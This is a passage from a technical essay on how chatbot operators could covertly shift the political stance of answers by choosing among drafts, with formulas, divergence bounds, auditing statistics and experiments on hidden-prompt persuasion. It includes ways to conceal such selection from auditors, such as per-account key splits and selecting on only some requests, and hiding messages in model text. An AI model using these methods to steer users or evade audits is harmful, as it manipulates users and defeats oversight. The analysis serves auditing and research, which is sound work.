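q ≈ 0.69 × 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.2 ≈ 0.41

A perfect scorer would have given 0.59. Iyengar uses the same acceptance probabilities for a system that gives no answer when it rejects every draft, whereas the loop here always gives one.

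More generally, let t be the share of favoured drafts that the scorer accepts and f the share of unfavoured ones. Without a cap, the rate after selection is

q = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The scorer multiplies the odds of a favoured answer by t/f. In the example, the odds start at 1 to 4 and the multiplier is 4, so they end up even. The table shows how the two kinds of error affect the result when p = 0.2.

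| Favoured drafts accepted | Unfavoured drafts accepted | Cap of 4 | Cap of 16 | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 59% | 97% | 100% |
| 80% | 0% | 53% | 94% | 100% |
| 100% | 20% | 46% | 56% | 56% |
| 80% | 20% | 41% | 50% | 50% |

An operator can make up for rejected favoured drafts by generating more, which mainly takes extra computation. But accepting unfavoured drafts limits how often the favoured stance can appear in the answers, and the limit is very low for a rare stance. When p is 1%, the scorer that accepts 80% of favoured drafts and 20% of unfavoured ones passes 0.8 favoured and 19.8 unfavoured drafts out of every 100, so the favoured stance can never appear in more than 3.9% of answers. To get a 1% stance into half of the answers, an operator would need a scorer 99 times as likely to accept a favoured draft as an unfavoured one.

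Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this ceiling in programming. They generated at least 200 programs per task on one benchmark and 50 per task on another, accepted those that passed basic tests, and then ran much more thorough tests to find which accepted programs were wrong. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the basic tests. For many of these models, even unlimited retries could not match a single attempt by a stronger model. When the researchers penalized returning a wrong program, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

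*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of mathematical reasoning, shows that the more attempts a problem needs before an answer passes, the more likely it is that the scorer was wrong to pass it. An operator selecting for stance would therefore retry most on the prompts where the scorer's approval is least reliable.

A scorer for plain political stances could do much better than 80% and 20%. The best rating model that Röttger and colleagues tested, Llama-3.1-70B, reached an F1 score of 0.77 on 500 human-labelled answers. F1 penalizes both missed and wrongly assigned labels, and a perfect score is 1. In most of its errors, the model confused one-sided answers with answers that briefly mentioned the other side, and merging those categories raised the score to 0.88. It almost never mistook a supportive answer for an opposing one. An operator that only wants to keep opposing answers from users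 could therefore use an ordinary open-weight model as its scorer.

### Selecting for a more slanted answer

Many answers take no clear side but still lean one way through what they emphasise or which claims they qualify. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) lists 38 such techniques, including adding caveats to only one side's arguments. Each can be defensible in a single answer, and the pattern shows only across many. To train a more balanced model, Phan, Kim and colleagues used a judge that compares each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic and scores it from 1 to 5, where 3 is balanced. An operator could use such a judge to reward answers that score 1 or 5 instead.

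When slant is graded, the operator picks the highest-scoring draft. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of four independent drafts is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, and the highest of 16 is 1.77 above it. The slant itself shifts by less than this when the scorer is imperfect. If score and slant are jointly normal, with correlation r among drafts for the same prompt, the expected shift in slant is r times the expected highest score, with both measured in standard deviations above their means.

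| Drafts | Perfect scorer (r = 1) | r = 0.70 | r = 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.24 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.76 | 0.68 |

The shifts are measured in standard deviations of slant among drafts for one prompt. If that standard deviation is half a point on a five-point scale, choosing from four drafts with a scorer of r = 0.70 would move the average answer by about 0.36 points. Improving the scorer can increase the shift more than generating more drafts does, since 100 drafts with the weakest scorer in the table produce a slightly smaller shift than four drafts with the middle one.

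Subtle slant is hard to score. When people rated the neutral passages in *Clash of Languages*, each rater's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.31 to 0.37 with the classifier's, while the scores of two people rating the same English passages had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. At a correlation of 0.34, best-of-16 would shift the slant a reader perceives by about 0.6 standard deviations. The actual shift may be smaller, because the passages covered many topics, while an operator needs a scorer that can tell apart several answers to the same question.

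*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how large that difference can be. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and Landesberg compared its scores with reference ratings of quality. The correlation was 0.47 over all the answers, which many developers would consider acceptable, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor ones, and a judge whose scores reflect this will agree with the reference ratings overall even if it can't pick the best of four answers. Similarly, a stance scorer could correctly rate answers about climate policy as further left than answers about policing and still be little help in choosing among drafts about policing.

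As a result, choosing by GPT-5's scores gave only 21% of the improvement over a random choice that perfect selection would have given. Under the normal model above, this percentage should equal the correlation within prompts. Results for five other judges on 500 of the prompts fit that prediction well.

| Judge | Correlation over all answers | Correlation within prompts | Share of possible improvement |
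|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

Tied scores were part of the problem. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt identical scores 67% of the time. In a separate test with two answers per prompt, asking it to compare the answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Direct comparison did not help in a stricter test that had four answers per prompt and counted every token the judge used.

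The four answers in the main experiment probably varied more than repeated drafts from one model would. Two came from the same model with the same system prompt, a third from that model with a different system prompt, and the fourth from a larger model. A pilot that used drafts from a single model was closer to hidden selection. The judge's overall correlation in the pilot was 0.70, but selection achieved only 2% of the possible improvement, a figure that is very uncertain because there were just 24 prompts. These results all concern quality, and judging which side an answer takes may be easier than judging which answer is better.

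Generating more drafts can even backfire when scores are graded. Sriraman and Block measure a scorer's error by how often it misjudges which of two typical drafts is better. They prove that best-of-n makes the best possible use of such a scorer if the operator tunes n. But when n is too large, the winning draft is increasingly likely to have scored well because of the scorer's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. For example, a scorer that counts phrases associated with one party might eventually pick an answer that quotes those phrases to criticise them.

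### What reranking has changed in experiments

A search of research papers found no experiment that measured how far reranking alone moves a chatbot's political slant, so the estimates above rest on arithmetic and on separate measurements of the quantities that go into it. Experiments on other attributes show that selection can change what users receive. In the Chai Research app, for example, choosing among just four replies made conversations noticeably longer.

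*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) measured how selection changed the formatting of answers. The researchers sampled n answers from Llama-3-8B at temperature 1 and served the one that a reward model scored highest. With a reward model they had deliberately biased towards bold text and lists, the share of served answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as n grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

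These shifts of nine and seven percentage points are modest. If every prompt had the same base rate, selecting only for bold text would have raised the share of answers containing it from 42.8% to 67% with two drafts. The reward model also scored everything else about the answers, so formatting decided only some of the choices. An operator who adds a small bonus for stance to an ordinary quality score should expect a similarly reduced effect, while one who scores stance alone should expect an effect closer to what the formulas predict.

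*BiasReducer* (2026) has different versions of one reward model choose from the same fixed pools of 16, 64 or 256 drafts, so any difference between the chosen answers must come from the reward model. It measures the answers' quality, word count and verbosity. The missing political experiment could use the same design and also rate the chosen answers for stance, which would show directly how much a reward model can slant them.

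### Steering that nobody intended

An operator that ranks drafts by quality, as Google says Gemini does, may unintentionally shift the stance of its model's answers if the scorer tends to prefer one side. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested open-source reward models on pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Every model gave higher scores to the left-leaning statements on average.

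They then trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, after removing explicitly political content from the training data. These models also favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases, and the larger models usually leaned further left. An operator who selected for truthfulness could therefore unintentionally select for a political leaning too. But the test used pairs of isolated statements, and real drafts also differ in length, detail and tone, which could outweigh a political preference in the score.

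A scorer can also inherit values from the model it is built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examined how reward models rank individual words. Those built on Llama favoured words associated with agency, such as achievement and independence, while those built on Gemma favoured words associated with communion, meaning warmth and connection to others. The original Llama and Gemma models showed the same difference before any reward training. Two operators who both select for helpfulness might therefore push advice about work or family in different directions if their scorers were built on different models.

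A weak preference can have a visible effect when it applies to every answer. Suppose a model's drafts lean left and right equally often, and a quality scorer has a correlation of 0.1 with leftward slant among drafts for the same prompt. Best-of-16 selection would then shift the average slant to the left by 0.18 standard deviations, and about 57% of served answers would lean left.

Selecting for balance doesn't remove the problem, because the result depends on the scorer's standard of balance. Phan and colleagues note that judging models differ in how much asymmetry they count as bias, and they used one model as the judge in training and another to evaluate the results. Amayuelas and colleagues used three judging models from different developers to assess the same pairs of answers, each pair arguing opposite sides of a topic. The strictest judge rated 85.9% of the pairs even-handed and the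 most lenient 97.2%, but all three rated the same topics as the most lopsided, and in the same direction.

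## What KL bounds do and do not limit

The estimates so far depend on the base rate p and on the scorer, but another limit depends only on the number of drafts, n. Best-of-n keeps the KL divergence between the served and reference distributions at or below ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.64 nats for four drafts and 1.84 for 16. These limits still allow large changes of stance. A simpler argument, based only on what the drafts contain, gives a stricter limit.

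### Where the formula comes from

Suppose a prompt has so many possible answers that no two drafts ever get the same score. Each draft has a rank u, the probability that an ordinary draft scores lower. A draft with u = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of ordinary drafts. For a single ordinary draft, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely.

Best-of-n serves the draft with the highest rank. That rank is below u only if all n drafts rank below u, which has probability u^n. The derivative of u^n, n·u^(n−1), is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of an answer with rank u. With four drafts, the best answers become four times as likely and an answer at the median becomes half as likely.

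The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over served answers:

KL = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u)

For an ordinary draft, −ln u is exponentially distributed with mean 1. The highest of n ranks corresponds to the smallest of n such values, which averages 1/n. The average of ln u for the selected draft is therefore −1/n, and the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This calculation uses ranks instead of texts, but it gives the divergence between the full texts. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives the same factor for texts and shows that this factor depends on a text only through its score.

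### An upper bound that researchers used as an equality

Beirami and colleagues show that the formula is only an upper bound on the divergence, and list six papers from 2020 to 2024 that treated it as exact. Their example is a model that answers yes or no with equal probability. If the operator prefers yes, the exact divergence is ln 2 minus the entropy of the served answers, a measure of how unpredictable they are.

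| Drafts | Users who get yes | Exact KL (nats) | Formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 0.131 | 0.193 |
| 4 | 94% | 0.459 | 0.636 |
| 16 | over 99.9% | 0.693 | 1.835 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 0.693 | 5.909 |

The formula keeps growing with n, but the exact value never exceeds ln 2, about 0.693, because selection can at most double the probability of yes.

The two differ because an answer with probability 0.5 takes up half the range of ranks. The factor n·u^(n−1) varies across that half, but only its average matters because every rank there stands for the same text. Averaging the factor can lower the KL divergence but never raise it, so the formula is always an upper bound.

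For long answers the formula can be almost exact. Beirami and colleagues prove that the gap is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two ordinary drafts are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the gap for 16 drafts is less than 0.0005 nats. The gap can be large when a model keeps giving the same answer, as it does to a question such as "What is the capital of France?"

Their proof assumes that every answer has its own score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to scorers that give many texts the same score. The extreme case is a pass-or-fail scorer, for which the divergence is well below the formula's value even when no two drafts are identical. With four drafts and a probability p = 0.2 that each one passes, the exact divergence is 0.365 nats, while the formula gives 0.636.

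Beirami and colleagues also give a tighter bound that uses the probability ε of the highest-scoring answer. This bound levels off at ln(1/ε) as n grows, instead of rising forever. For a retry loop with no cap, they find the divergence is exactly ln(1/p), where p is the share of drafts that pass. At p = 0.2 this is 1.61 nats, because the loop makes every passing answer five times as likely.

### Limits on other measures of change

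Mroueh derives similar bounds for best-of-n, using several other measures of the difference between two distributions. All of these bounds depend only on n.

| Measure | Bound | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | ln n − (n − 1)/n | 0.19 | 0.64 | 1.84 |
| Reversed KL divergence | n − 1 − ln n | 0.31 | 1.61 | 12.23 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.78 |
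| Chi-squared | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 0.33 | 1.29 | 7.26 |
| Hellinger | 2(√n − 1)²/(n + 1) | 0.11 | 0.40 | 1.06 |

The chi-squared divergence is the squared distance of each answer's served-to-reference ratio from 1, averaged over ordinary drafts. The Hellinger measure is the same average with the square root of the ratio in place of the ratio. Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL and has a setting for how heavily the largest ratios count. At the extreme setting the bound is ln n, so best-of-n makes no answer more than n times as likely.

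Total variation is the most useful of these for stance because it limits the change in the probability of any event. With four drafts, best-of-n cannot change the probability of a stance by more than 47 percentage points.

KL bounds work better when slant is a matter of degree. If slant is normally distributed among ordinary drafts, Mroueh's results imply that no served distribution can shift the average slant by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations. For best-of-4, the bound is 1.13 standard deviations, and a perfect scorer achieves 1.03. For best-of-16, the figures are 1.92 and 1.77. Doubling the shift permitted for best-of-4 takes four times the KL divergence, or about 34 drafts.

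Soft best-of-n makes the choice among drafts partly random. In the earlier example, where choosing among four drafts this way raised a 20% stance to 45%, the exact KL divergence is 0.16 nats. An older bound, based only on the range of scores and the number of drafts, gives 1.05. Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis prove in *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (October 2026) that the divergence never exceeds the value it would reach with unlimited drafts. This bound is much tighter, at 0.47 nats in the example.

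They also give a bound that an operator can estimate from the weights of the drafts in each batch. In the example, it is 0.25 nats. It can exceed the unlimited-draft value by at most ln 2, and their numerical search suggests the largest possible excess is nearer 0.15. An outside auditor cannot calculate the bound because it requires the scores of the discarded drafts.

### A limit that holds under any selection rule

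*The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling* (Block and Polyanskiy, 2023) defines a selection rule as any way of choosing one of n independent samples. One short argument covers all such rules, including those that compare the samples or use a coin toss, a secret key or the user's identity.

Suppose that each draft has probability p of supporting a new tax. The user can receive a supportive answer only if at least one draft is supportive, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If all n drafts are supportive, which has probability p^n, the user must receive one. The rate q after selection therefore satisfies

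p^n ≤ q ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^n

Best-of-n with a perfect scorer reaches the upper limit, and the same scorer with its preference reversed reaches the lower one. With p = 0.2 and four drafts, an operator can set the rate of support for the tax anywhere between 0.16% and 59%. The same argument applies to any other property of an answer, such as whether it names a particular company or sets off an auditor's alarm.

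Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026), in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models*, prove a looser version in which selecting from n drafts makes an event at most n times as likely. They add the n drafts' probabilities instead of calculating the probability that the event occurs in at least one draft. This limit of np also holds when the drafts are not independent, as long as each draft on its own follows the reference distribution. If an operator could coordinate the sampling so that no two of four drafts supported the tax, selection could raise support from 20% to 80%.

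The largest possible shift is the maximum of 1 − (1 − p)^n − p over p, which occurs where 1 − p = n^(−1/(n−1)).

| Drafts | Rate before selection | Rate after selection | Largest shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| 4 | 37% | 84% | 47 points |
| 16 | 17% | 95% | 78 points |
| 100 | 5% | 99% | 94 points |

These values match Mroueh's total variation bound. Mroueh proves the bound for best-of-n, and the argument here extends it to every rule that serves one of n independent drafts. The bound also applies to graded ratings. On a five-point scale, which spans four points, choosing among four drafts can move the average rating by at most 4 × 0.47 ≈ 1.9 points.

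Applying 1 − (1 − p)^n to the average p of many prompts overstates what selection can do, so the result is still an upper bound.

The limit for whole answers does not apply when an operator selects block by block, because the operator chooses again at every block. Each choice among n candidates can make a continuation up to n times as likely, and the KL divergences of the blocks add up. A 400-token answer has 25 blocks of 16 tokens, so with four candidates per block the bound is 25 × 0.636 ≈ 15.9 nats, compared with 0.636 nats for one choice among four whole answers. An operator who reports only the number of candidates has therefore not given enough information to bound the shift.

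### How much the KL bound overstates

A KL bound on whole answers also limits the stance rate. Sorting answers into two groups discards information, so the divergence between the two yes-or-no rates cannot exceed the divergence between the full distributions. *Mining or Synthesis?* uses this step, the data processing inequality, for correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. For a stance it gives

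q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

With p = 0.2 and n = 4, the largest q that satisfies this is about 0.72, while the true maximum is 0.59. Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation to at most √(KL/2), gives a cruder bound. It allows a shift of 56 percentage points, for a ceiling of 0.76. The table compares the ceilings for four drafts at three base rates.

| Method | p = 1% | p = 20% | p = 50% |
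|---|---|---|---|
| At least one favourable draft | 4% | 59% | 94% |
| At most n times as likely | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| Total variation bound | 48% | 67% | 97% |
| KL bound | 26% | 72% | 99% |
| KL bound with Pinsker's inequality | 57% | 76% | 100% |

The KL bound is loosest for rare stances. It would allow a stance found in 1% of answers to rise to 26%, a 26-fold increase, although selecting from four drafts can make a stance at most four times as common. KL is an average, so the bound allows selection to make a few answers much more likely if the probabilities of the rest barely change.

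The bound also includes changes unrelated to the stance. Suppose a scorer ranks every draft that supports the tax above every draft that does not, and ranks the drafts within each group by how persuasive they are. Best-of-4 then uses the full 0.636 nats when p = 0.2. The change of stance accounts for 0.365 nats, and the remaining 0.271 comes from favouring the more persuasive drafts within each group.

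### Why a small divergence can mean a large change of stance

Raising the share of answers that take a stance from 50% to 75% requires a KL divergence of only 0.131 nats per answer, and even raising it from 1% to 100% requires only 4.61 nats, if nothing else about the answers changes.

These figures are small compared with the ordinary randomness of a long text. If each token has half a nat of randomness on average, a 400-token answer has 200 nats. A user's opinion may depend on which side the answer takes, but that choice accounts for less than one nat when the model is evenly divided. Spread over 400 tokens, 0.131 nats is about 0.0003 nats per token.

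Beirami and colleagues suggest that their bound could help compliance teams guarantee that a served system stays close to a safe reference model. That may be reasonable for general capabilities, which depend on many features of the text. But a guarantee of less than 0.2 nats per answer would still permit the stance rate on a contested question to shift from 50% to 80%, so limiting political slant requires limiting the stance rate itself.

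KL is also a poor guide to how many drafts a shift takes. Moving a stance from 50% to 64% and moving one from 0.1% to 2% both take about 0.04 nats. With a perfect scorer, the first shift takes two drafts and the second takes 21.

Block and Polyanskiy consider an operator that wants to imitate a target distribution to within a total variation distance of ε. If the operator knows only the target's KL divergence from the model's distribution, the number of drafts guaranteed to be enough grows roughly as e^(KL/ε). Suppose the target contains only favoured answers, each draft has a probability p = 0.2 of being favoured, and ε is 0.1. The divergence is then 1.61 nats, and e^(KL/ε) is nearly ten million. But 11 drafts are enough, because the probability that none is favoured is 0.8^11, or about 0.09, which is below ε.

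The much smaller number arises because no answer in this target is more than five times as common as in the reference distribution. Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, base their estimate on coverage, the share of target answers that are at least M times as common as in the reference. If that share is small enough, about M × ln(1/ε) drafts suffice, up to constants and logarithmic factors. Here that gives 5 × 2.3 ≈ 11.5. Sriraman and Block analyze best-of-n using a closely related measure instead of KL.

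One answer reveals little, but KL divergences add up over independent answers. At 0.131 nats each, 35 answers give a total of about 4.6 nats, so they are typically about 100 times as probable with selection as without it. The evidence of selection keeps growing as answers accumulate, even though the stance rate stays at 75%. How many answers an auditor needs in practice also depends on what the auditor knows about the reference distribution.

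Pinsker's inequality also sets a minimum divergence for a given shift. A shift of 25 points requires a divergence of at least 2 × 0.25² = 0.125 nats per answer, so an operator cannot cause a large shift without leaving some statistical evidence. If the operator selects on only a random tenth of requests, the rate rises from 50% to 52.5% and the divergence falls to 0.00125 nats, so a tenth of the shift leaves about a hundredth of the evidence per answer.

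### Why the accepted-or-rejected label carries all the evidence

As with the perfect scorer earlier, a pass-or-fail filter multiplies the probability of every answer the scorer accepts by one factor and the probability of every answer it rejects by another. The relative probabilities of answers within each group therefore stay the same. If the scorer accepts a share a of ordinary drafts and would accept a share b of served answers, the factor is b/a for accepted answers and (1 − b)/(1 − a) for rejected ones.

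Suppose that an auditor collects m answers to one prompt, k of which the scorer would accept. The ratio of their probability with selection to their probability without it is

(b/a)^k × ((1 − b)/(1 − a))^(m − k)

This ratio depends on the texts only through k. That makes k a sufficient statistic, meaning that once it is known, the full texts provide no further evidence about the filter. An auditor can use vocabulary, sentence length and how natural the prose seems only to guess which class an answer belongs to.

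The class here is the one the scorer assigns, which may differ from the side the answer really takes. The earlier scorer accepts 80% of favoured drafts and 20% of unfavoured ones. With p = 0.2 and a cap of four, the share of answers it accepts rises from 32% to 79%, but the share that are actually favoured rises only from 20% to 41%.

| What the auditor can label | Before selection | After selection | Evidence per answer |
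|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the operator's scorer accepts the answer | 32% | 79% | 0.46 nats |
| Which side the answer really takes | 20% | 41% | 0.11 nats |

An auditor with a copy of the operator's scorer would get about four times as much evidence from each answer as one who could judge political stance perfectly. The scorer's mistakes help identify it, because the served answers include unusually many of the unfavoured drafts that it wrongly accepts. If the scorer gives graded scores, the auditor would use the score instead of the label, because the probability ratio for best-of-n depends only on how the answer ranks.

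### Selection by secret key

Selection does not have to change the served distribution. Some watermarks use a secret key to make random-looking choices that the key's owner can later recognise. A watermark is distortion-free if, averaged over all possible keys, each output has the same probability as it would without the watermark. Yossef and colleagues report that Google DeepMind deployed SynthID-Text, a watermark with a distortion-free version, in Gemini, and that Anthropic later adopted a version of it for Claude.

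Their own method, which they test mainly on images, chooses among complete drafts. It groups the drafts by content, and the key gives each group a random-looking score. The method then adjusts for group size, so that a group containing three of eight drafts wins for three eighths of all keys. Across all keys, every draft is equally likely to be chosen, so the output has the same probability distribution as a single ordinary draft.

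If a selection rule keeps every answer's original probability, it also keeps every stance's, so q = p and an operator cannot use the rule to move the average stance. Near-perfect concealment is nearly as restrictive. If the total variation distance between the served and reference distributions is 0.01, no stance's probability can change by more than one percentage point.

Steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking material, relies on the same kind of selection. Suppose a key divides the possible answers into two equally likely classes, one for 0 and one for 1. The operator generates drafts until one falls in the class for the next bit of the message. If the message is encrypted, so its bits look random, users receive answers from each class half the time and every answer keeps its original probability. The recipient can read the message with the key, but the average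 stance of the answers does not change.

Christian Cachin measured the security of systems for hiding messages by the KL divergence between ordinary and message-carrying material. Nicholas Hopper, John Langford and Luis von Ahn instead asked whether an observer with realistic computing power could tell the two apart. In *Look Who's Talking Now*, Silva, Sala and Gabrys (2024) derive limits on how much hidden information a language model's text can carry when the model is allowed to deviate somewhat from its usual outputs.

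The distortion-free guarantee applies only to the average over keys. As Yossef and colleagues note, any one key biases the output toward particular kinds of content, which makes the watermark detectable. In their image tests with 32 drafts and a reused key, variety among images for the same prompt fell by about 1%. That is reassuring for image quality, but a key that divided answers by political stance could have a much larger effect.

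For example, an operator could divide its users into two equal groups and generate two drafts for each request, choosing a yes draft whenever there is one for the first group and a no draft whenever there is one for the second. If the model answers yes half the time, the first group gets yes 75% of the time and the second 25%, but the overall rate is still 50%. With two drafts the shifts cancel at any base rate p, because the average of 1 − (1 − p)² and p² is p. With more drafts they generally don't cancel unless the operator adjusts the rule. At p = 0.2, the same rule with four drafts would raise the overall rate to about 30%.

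An auditor who pools the answers from both groups sees the model's usual rate, which gives no evidence of selection. Comparing the groups reveals a difference of 50 percentage points. If the operator assigns accounts to groups at random, asking a question once from each of many new accounts doesn't reveal the selection either. The auditor would have to ask repeatedly from the same accounts. Two answers from one account would agree 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% without selection.

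## Whether a hidden slant changes what users think

A shift in a chatbot's stance rate matters mainly if it changes what users think. None of the experiments below selected drafts by the side they took and then measured users' opinions. The closest experiment used selection to make one-sided replies more persuasive, and the others slanted the answers with a hidden prompt.

### Choosing the most persuasive reply

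*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. British adults discussed one issue with a chatbot prompted to persuade them of a particular position. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after. A control group talked to a chatbot about something non-political, such as cats or dogs. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings.

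In some conditions, a reward model chose each of the chatbot's replies from several candidates, a method called best-of-n. Hackenburg and colleagues trained the reward model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how far a conversation would shift the participant's opinion. The chatbot generated 12 candidates for each reply in the second experiment and 20 in the third, or 84 and 140 candidates in a typical conversation. All the candidates argued for the side set in the prompt, so the slant came from the prompt, and selection only made the replies more persuasive.

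The table shows the effect in points, with and without selection, for models that had no other training in persuasion.

| Model | Candidates per reply | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 5.9 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 12 | 7.6 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 12 | 8.4 | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 12 | 8.6 | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 12 | 11.4 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 20 | 8.6 | 8.9 |
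| Grok-3 | 20 | 9.1 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.5 | 20 | 10.5 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 20 | 11.8 | 12.7 |

On its own, selection added 2.45 points for the two Llama models combined. Selection made the smaller model about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Fine-tuning the same models on about 9,000 persuasive conversations added only 0.39 points, which could easily be due to chance.

For the commercial models, selection added an average of only 0.63 points. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models give more consistent replies, leaving the reward model less to choose from. They also think selection could have a larger effect than their results show, because the candidates for each reply all came from the same prompt. Giving the reward model personal details about the participant, such as age, party and reasons for their view, improved its choices by less than one point.

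Selection also made the Llama models less accurate. The share of factual claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.2 percentage points, although the researchers had not trained the reward model to prefer false claims. The selected replies contained about 1.15 more claims per conversation. Across different prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about a seventh of the gain from selection, so the reward model probably favored other features of the replies too.

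Many users ask one question and leave, so they receive something closer to a single message than to a conversation. In the first experiment, a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points and a conversation with it by 8.8, both without selection. A month later, the message's effect was 3.0 points, about half its original size, and the conversation's was 3.2, so nearly all of the conversation's advantage had gone.

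### A covert prompt over eight weeks

Researchers paid the participants in these experiments to talk about politics. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would keep up such demanding conversations by choice. *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, describes the real-world impact as uncertain for the same reason.

Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot platform with features such as web search and voice, and 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota used it for four weeks before the experiment started. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of them used a version covertly prompted to argue against their views on universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone. The prompt limited the chatbot to one or two sentences on the subject per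 conversation.

The other 1,738 participants used the chatbot without that prompt. At the end of the eight weeks, 632 of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert prompt shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers also looked at support for a payment of $1,500 a month, as a rough guide to votes. The covert prompt changed that support by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the open conversation changed it by 21 points.

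One reason for the difference is that 40% of the participants with the covert prompt never saw the chatbot mention UBI, which came up in only about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third had seen a mention. The researchers then added economic news and conversation suggestions to the platform for everyone. They estimate that reaching the same number of people without these additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

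But rare exposure explains only part of the difference. For participants who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most opportunities to bring up UBI had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, yet their views shifted no more.

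The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming UBI, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Their effect may also have faded quickly. Among participants whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.099 standard deviations, although these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

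Participants whose chatbot had the covert prompt still rated it as slightly more biased (by about 0.12 standard deviations) and slightly more likely to be trying to persuade them (by about 0.13). They were also a little less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they did not send measurably fewer messages.

### When the user is already discussing the topic

A covert prompt was much more effective when the conversation was already about its subject. In the four weeks before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They secretly instructed the chatbot either to argue that social media benefits mental health, without volunteering any harms, or to give a balanced account.

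The one-sided version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with the balanced one, about five times the effect of the UBI prompt. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, and after about nine weeks it was 0.03 and no longer statistically significant. Beliefs about harm changed most. Participants became less likely to agree that heavy use harms young people or that scientists consider social media harmful, but their support for banning it for under-16s did not change measurably. Changing people's beliefs about an issue may therefore have little effect on the policies they support.

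In an earlier experiment on the same topic, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some wrote alone, while others used a writing assistant that showed suggested text from GPT-3, which they could accept word by word. A hidden prompt made the suggestions argue that social media was good or that it was bad. The slant affected both what participants wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey.

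Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion, because the model makes some opinions easier to express without anyone writing a message for a particular audience. They used a strong slant to find out whether such influence was possible. Co-writing may also influence people differently from reading a chatbot's answer, since people who accept a suggestion adopt it as their own statement.

### What carries over to selection

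Selection could not have done what the UBI prompt did, because ordinary drafts almost never bring up UBI. In the control group, the chatbot argued against the participant's view in about 0.01 conversations per person over the eight weeks, compared with 1.21 under the covert prompt. Best-of-4 selection could at most quadruple the control group's rate, to roughly 0.04.

Selection has more opportunity to influence users on topics they raise themselves, because it can act on every answer about the topic, and on the whole answer instead of a sentence or two. The social media test is the best available evidence for this case, but it probably overstates the effect. Its prompt told the chatbot to leave out harms and look for favourable sources, while a model without such instructions will often mention both sides.

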